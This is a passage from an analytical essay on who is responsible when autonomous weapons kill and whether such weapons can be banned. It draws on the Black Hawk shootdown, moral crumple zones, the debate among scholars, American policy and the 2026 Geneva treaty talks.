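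Nobody was convicted of homicide. The officer who investigated the AWACS crew thought some of them could be charged with negligent homicide, but he advised against it because the pilots' misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". The wingman was charged with negligent homicide. A military judge recommended dropping the charge because the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman replied, which would have relieved the wingman of his duty to identify the helicopters himself. In both cases, one person's action became a reason not to prosecute another. The lead pilot received a letter of reprimand.

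So a network full of people doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for a disaster. But this case differs from the gap Sparrow described, because it would have been fair to hold the pilots responsible. They could have flown past again, as the wingman later admitted they should have, and their orders required them to report an unidentified aircraft to a commander aboard the AWACS. The Air Force did hold them responsible, though rather mildly.

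If autonomous weapons had replaced the F-15s, there would have been no pilots to reprimand. Investigators would have had to ask whether any of the planners, controllers or programmers could have foreseen the software's mistake.

### Moral crumple zones

Blame can also fall on one person who doesn't deserve most of it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

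Automation takes over most of the work and gives more influence to the designers and managers behind it, but American regulations still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Pilots who mostly monitor a computer lose skill and attention, yet they must take over when the situation is hardest to handle. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so if the handover goes wrong, the failure is attributed to the pilot. News reports of "human error" then tend to blame the pilot before an inquiry is finished.

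Elish's main aviation case is Air France flight 447, whose wreck the Remus robots later found. Ice blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. A junior pilot, probably panicking, pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard.

The pilots made serious mistakes, but the design made them harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The nose eventually rose so steeply that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. CNN's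 report first described the pilots' "total loss of cognitive control" and covered what Airbus knew in its second half.

Elish cites Mindell twice, and neither citation is about weapons. In a footnote about earlier work with Tim Hwang on the history of lawsuits over autopilots, Elish says that similar work supports its conclusions, "most notably, Mindell 2015". In the Air France discussion, Elish cites him on the tendency to overestimate machines and underestimate people. Elish uses Mindell as a historian of automation and doesn't rely on his claim that full autonomy is a myth.

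The paper's cases are all civilian, but one resembles a weapon with a person on the loop. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Someone with a few seconds to veto a drone's attack could easily end up in the same position. Sparrow had already warned that armies might solve their responsibility problem by unfairly blaming commanders.

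Mindell's design advice could leave a person in charge without enough time or information. Such a person adds little safety but is convenient to blame. Mindell would presumably agree, since his "perfect five" requires automation that its user can understand.

Crumple zones can also be avoided. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer was blamed instead of the technicians. Elish thinks it mattered that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Mindell's questions about who acted, and when, could similarly help investigators by directing attention to people who were nowhere near the accident.

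### Joint responsibility and the comparison with soldiers

Seumas Miller, an Australian philosopher, denies that autonomous weapons create a gap in moral responsibility, "even if there is a legal responsibility gap". In his view, if politicians and commanders deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that it is unpredictable, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

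Miller calls this "joint" responsibility, meaning responsibility for something people did together. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be planting a bomb, a drone crew studies video of him, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. All of them took part in the killing and are responsible for it. He adds that armies can design the legal duties of each role to match this moral responsibility.

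Mindell needs something like this, because it explains how spreading control could spread responsibility without eliminating it. It works well for reckless deployments but less well for careful ones. Almost everyone who handles a complicated weapon knows that it might go wrong. If that knowledge is enough for blame, everyone involved is to blame for every accident. If it isn't, there must be some acceptable level of risk, and nobody is to blame for deaths that occur when the risk is below that level. Sparrow could accept that if such deaths were rare, as he accepts other accidents of war.

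Miller goes on to assume that lethal weapons with people out of the loop are morally unacceptable, so finding someone responsible for such a weapon is not enough to justify using it.

Others who reply to Sparrow place responsibility higher up. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. The Black Hawk operation had a chain of command too, which is a reason for caution. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a weapon does. This is fairer than blaming an unwilling officer, but volunteering doesn't give anyone the knowledge or intent that a criminal conviction requires.

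Heller argues that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap for human soldiers. A soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance honestly believing it is a tank has not committed a war crime. The F-15 pilots made a similar mistake, although their victims were on their own side. If autonomous weapons made fewer such mistakes, there would be fewer deaths for which nobody was criminally responsible.

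This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a single unaccountable death would justify a ban. But Heller counts only war crimes, and armies have other ways to hold people responsible. The wingman faced a homicide charge under ordinary military law, and both pilots lost their flying status. A soldier who makes a terrible mistake can also explain it to an inquiry and to the victims' families, and Sparrow thinks such an explanation is part of what we owe the dead.

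In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), the international lawyer Marta Bo rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons. She points out that armies mostly plan to use people and machines in teams, so human errors are hard to separate from machine errors. One example is Lavender, software that the Israeli military has used to mark people in Gaza as targets. According to a source quoted by *+972 Magazine*, staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male.

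Much like Mindell, Bo describes people and machines as shaping each other's decisions. Bo warns that responsibility could therefore become "so diffused and obscured that it is effectively erased", or that courts could wrongly place it on operators, as Elish describes. Bo wants to rethink criminal responsibility, and expects cases to depend more on whether people foresaw the risk of harm, or failed to supervise the system, than on whether they intended the harm. These are predictions, since nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving such systems when Bo wrote.

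If the law did move that way, Mindell's four questions would be a good start for a prosecutor, who would still have to prove what each person involved could have foreseen.

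## Whether the argument supports or undercuts a ban

Elish cites Mindell on the history of automation rather than on weapons. Other writers on autonomous weapons make arguments that resemble his, but the resemblance doesn't show that he influenced them. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that revised American policy on these weapons in 2023, never mentions Mindell in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). But he makes a similar argument, that there is "always a human responsible for the use of force", since somebody authorises it, approves the mission and sends the forces into the field.

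Horowitz concludes that the United States should field autonomous weapons sooner, because it may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman also denies that machines act apart from people, yet she has long supported a ban. So the premise that people are always involved doesn't settle whether to ban autonomous weapons, which depends largely on what the ban would cover.

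### What counts as autonomous

Mindell's argument suggests a dilemma for anyone drafting a ban. If an autonomous weapon is one that acts independently of people, none exist, and the ban forbids nothing. If it is any weapon that completes an attack on its own after someone releases it, the ban covers kinds of guided missile that armed forces have used since the 1950s, and no major power will sign. Mindell hasn't argued this himself, though his remarks at Google point in that direction.

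A ban on autonomous weapons could forbid nothing if it used a definition like Britain's former one. For some years the Ministry of Defence called a system autonomous only if it could understand higher-level intent, which meant roughly that it could grasp what a commander wanted and work out how to achieve it. No weapon of the time came close. A Harpy matches radar signals against a list, and nothing in it represents why anyone wants the radar destroyed, so under this definition it was merely automated. A government could have promised never to build autonomous weapons and still kept buying Harpies. Mindell's "full autonomy" is about as demanding, so his demonstration that no system meets it shouldn't reassure anyone who is worried about the Harpy.

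Most campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, use the functional definition, which classifies a weapon only by what it does after activation. The Pentagon's definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it in 2012, is nearly the same. A weapon can meet this definition despite the people around it, so even if Mindell is right, the weapons campaigners want to ban still fit it.

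Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, write that weapons completely beyond human control are mostly "a conceptual possibility rather than an actual military reality". That is close to Mindell's view. But they acknowledge in the same sentence that automation is advancing and that people have ever fewer ways to intervene. Supporters of a ban can accept all of this, because their concern is that people will lose the chance to intervene.

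The functional definition does cover a lot, including the Phalanx, a Gatling gun that the US Navy has used to defend ships since 1980 and that hardly anyone wants to ban. Horowitz explains that a sailor normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when there are more incoming missiles than a person can track.

For this reason, many states and campaigners propose to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Under the ICRC's 2021 proposal, states would prohibit weapons whose effects their users can't adequately predict, and weapons that target people. They would limit all others by type of target, area, duration and situation, and require that people can supervise them and switch them off. States could keep the Phalanx, but not a drone that recognises and attacks soldiers. This resolves most of the dilemma, since a broad definition of autonomous weapons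 no longer implies a broad ban.

Regulating the rest is harder than it sounds. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers add a person to an automated system and expect the strengths of both, but the combination has weaknesses of its own. In sixteen known cases, Tesla's software switched off its autopilot less than a second before a crash, too late for the driver to act. The three law professors take no side on whether machines should make such decisions. They advise lawmakers to state what the person is there to do, then regulate the whole system so that the person can do it.

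Mindell gives engineers much the same advice, and it matters for how a treaty is worded. If the treaty requires only that a person approve each attack, the 20-second checks that Israeli staff reportedly made on Lavender's targets would satisfy it.

Washington is also still debating definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of any agreed meaning as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes updating the definition so that a kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, can itself count as a weapon system. This proposal has some merit. Suppose one program finds targets, another assigns them, and each drone flies to the coordinates it receives. No single drone selects a target, so a definition that covers only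 one munition at a time would miss the arrangement. Mindell's practice of examining the system around a machine is useful here, and in this case it would make a ban wider.

### Frank Kendall's case against a ban

The practical objections to a ban are more serious than the charge that autonomy is a myth. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, sets them out in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, an excerpt from his book. He writes that lethal autonomy is "essentially with us now", which is one of his reasons for thinking a ban would fail. Under the functional definition, he is right that these weapons exist. But opponents of a ban can't claim, under the same definition, both that autonomous weapons don't exist and that there are too many of them to ban.

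Kendall says he doesn't know how to draw a line between existing systems and the ones a treaty would forbid. Separating defensive weapons from offensive ones fails because an autonomous air defence system can shoot down a civilian airliner. Separating degrees of autonomy fails too, because the ability to detect targets, infer an enemy's intent and plan an attack improves gradually, with no natural stopping point. A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would cover cruise missiles but miss crewed vehicles that can also operate autonomously.

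He then grants that there is one sharp boundary, between preparing to attack and "actually pulling the trigger", which is very nearly the line campaigners want. But he objects that crossing it is technically trivial and easy to hide. In a modern weapon the trigger is usually a digital switch, often some distance from the gun or warhead, and a cheat only has to give the software some way to close it. Catching this would take detailed design information and very intrusive inspections, which states won't allow and which would be nearly impossible to carry out anyway.

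This is a good argument, and the cases from Libya and Ukraine support it. A Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not a person is flying it. Even an honest government could build everything except the switch to autonomous operation and add that in the first week of a war.

However, Kendall's alternative has the same weakness. He would drop the ban and hold people accountable under the existing law of armed conflict. Designers, testers, buyers, operators and political leaders would all have a legal duty to make sure a weapon complies. But if inspectors can't tell whether a person or a program closed the switch, a court will also struggle to tell, and it needs to know that to decide whom to punish. An attack sometimes leaves wreckage, as in Zaporizhzhia, but such evidence would help to enforce a ban as much as it would help a prosecutor.

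Some of his proposals are worth having with or without a treaty. He suggests that a named official certify each weapon, as regulators certify aircraft, and that states accept less collateral damage from machines than they accept from people. In some cases he would also use strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. It could therefore hold liable the tester and the planner who each knew half of what was wrong. Strict liability suits compensation better than war crimes trials, and it helps people only after the weapon has hit them.

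Kendall also asks why anyone would prefer that humans kill and die in war when machines could do it for them. This would be hard to answer if machines fought only machines, but they also kill people, including the three civilians who died near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

### Refusing to build a weapon

Kendall thinks nobody can stop lethal autonomy or even slow it much. Mindell's attack on the myth of linear progress seems to count against this view. If technology has no natural direction, a weapon selects its own targets because somebody decided it should, and people can decide otherwise. This is probably the best argument supporters of a ban could draw from his work, though he hasn't made it himself.

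Suchman, a former Xerox researcher who became a professor at Lancaster University, and Jutta Weber, a German scholar of technology, have made a very similar argument. They say that the automation of weapons results from particular choices and investments in which people can intervene, so it is not inevitable. They also say that autonomy belongs to arrangements of people and machines rather than to a machine alone. Mindell mostly concludes that engineers should design these arrangements well, while Suchman and Weber also ask whether some of them should exist.

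Suchman's chapter in Bächle and Bareis's edited volume is subtitled "Expanding the Frame of Meaningful Human Control from Military Operations to Democratic Governance". If the frame is expanded that far, the wrapper of human control includes the voters and legislators who decide what an army may buy. A parliament that refuses a weapon is then exercising human control over it, at an earlier stage than a sailor with an abort button.

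A country can be free in principle to refuse a technology, but refusing can put it at a serious disadvantage. In Ukraine, an army that refused automatic guidance would have lost more of its attacks to jamming. Kendall reports hearing several liberal democracies say publicly that they will pursue the technology for fear that less principled nations will. Mindell's reply to Peter Singer doesn't address this problem, since competition can lead countries to make the same choice even if technology has no direction of its own. This competition suggests why supporters want a treaty, since a country that refuses alone takes a risk that it would not take if its rivals refused as well.

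Landmines are the best precedent for a ban. They too have a wrapper of human control, yet in 1997 states agreed on the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines for the countries that join it. The Convention defines these mines by their trigger, which is the presence, proximity or contact of a person.

The Convention even treats the same weapon differently depending on how it is triggered. A Claymore is a mine that fires steel balls in one direction. The Convention lets a soldier set it off by remote control but forbids rigging it to a tripwire. More than 160 countries joined, even though a tripwire is at least as easy to add as Kendall's hidden switch and the Convention has no routine inspections. It relies on states to report on themselves and destroy their stockpiles, and on the disgrace of being caught.

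The Mine Ban Treaty is an imperfect precedent for banning autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025 five members that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice that they would leave, which shows that support for a ban can weaken when a threat is close. Mines also stay in the ground for decades and cause injuries that can be filmed, while a drone strike on the wrong target may leave only a crater and a dispute about who was flying the drone. Still, the treaty shows that human involvement in a weapon doesn't make it impossible to ban.

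### What American policy permits

When Mindell told his audience at Google "we don't do that", the policy in force was the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2012). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, explains that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. Horowitz recalls that many people inside the Pentagon made the same mistake as Mindell, believing that the directive prohibited these weapons, while campaigners outside imagined "killer robots in the basement".

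The 2023 version doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon either. It requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force, and an extra review for some systems. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a system before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before fielding. Weapons that defend ships and bases are exempt from the review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of "urgent military need". Under a law recorded in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and how long it will last.

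Mindell's remark about "some kind of human approval process" has held up better, but mainly because "some kind" is so broad. In one of Horowitz's examples, a commander approves a mission to attack enemy bombers, and an uncrewed combat aircraft finds them and fires. Horowitz counts the commander's decision as human judgment. That judgment covers a mission and a class of target, as with the Harpy, and whether it is enough depends on what else is flying nearby. Horowitz accepts that such weapons are easier to justify in "cleaner" surroundings, and that an autonomous tank would need much more oversight.

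He also explains that Washington has always opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. This is a fair point about the F-16 pilot who bombs through cloud, but it could also be a reason to supervise guided weapons better.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical and legal problems, and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. The criticism seems right if the aim is to keep people deciding whom to attack. The 2012 directive had the narrower stated aim of making failures that lead to "unintended engagements" less likely, and a weapon that reliably hits what its software selects could meet that aim.

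Mindell expected officers to favour a stronger policy, but so far the pressure has mostly been for a weaker one. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, with a further review every year.

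A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to the defense secretary to ask whether anyone had analysed the risks of such a quick rewrite. He warned of friendly fire, and of allies closing their bases to American forces after an accident. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. An annual review could tighten the rules as well as loosen them. But a policy that each administration can rewrite in three months is a weak substitute for a treaty, whatever the current text requires.

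### The talks in Geneva

The treaty talks reached their own deadline in November 2026, at a CCW review conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of the year, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The CCW decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

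*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how delegates weakened the text. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account is openly partisan but more detailed. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets around every operative part of the plan. The protocol became an "instrument", and under one draft sentence it would mostly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

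At about two on Saturday morning, a still weaker draft included a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three the draft contained neither.

The dispute in these accounts was over whether states should accept new binding rules at all, and over who could veto them. Nobody blocked a treaty by arguing that full autonomy is a myth. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" while allowing that it might fall short. Removing the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions, which would have left room for the ICRC's approach, doesn't rule that approach out. But Russia and the United States can each block it again in 2028.

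Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. Supporters of the landmine ban did this because a CCW conference in 1996 produced only tighter limits on mines. Canada and its allies began separate talks, in which no state had a veto, and had a treaty open for signature by the end of 1997. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could do the same, though Russia and the United States would probably not join.
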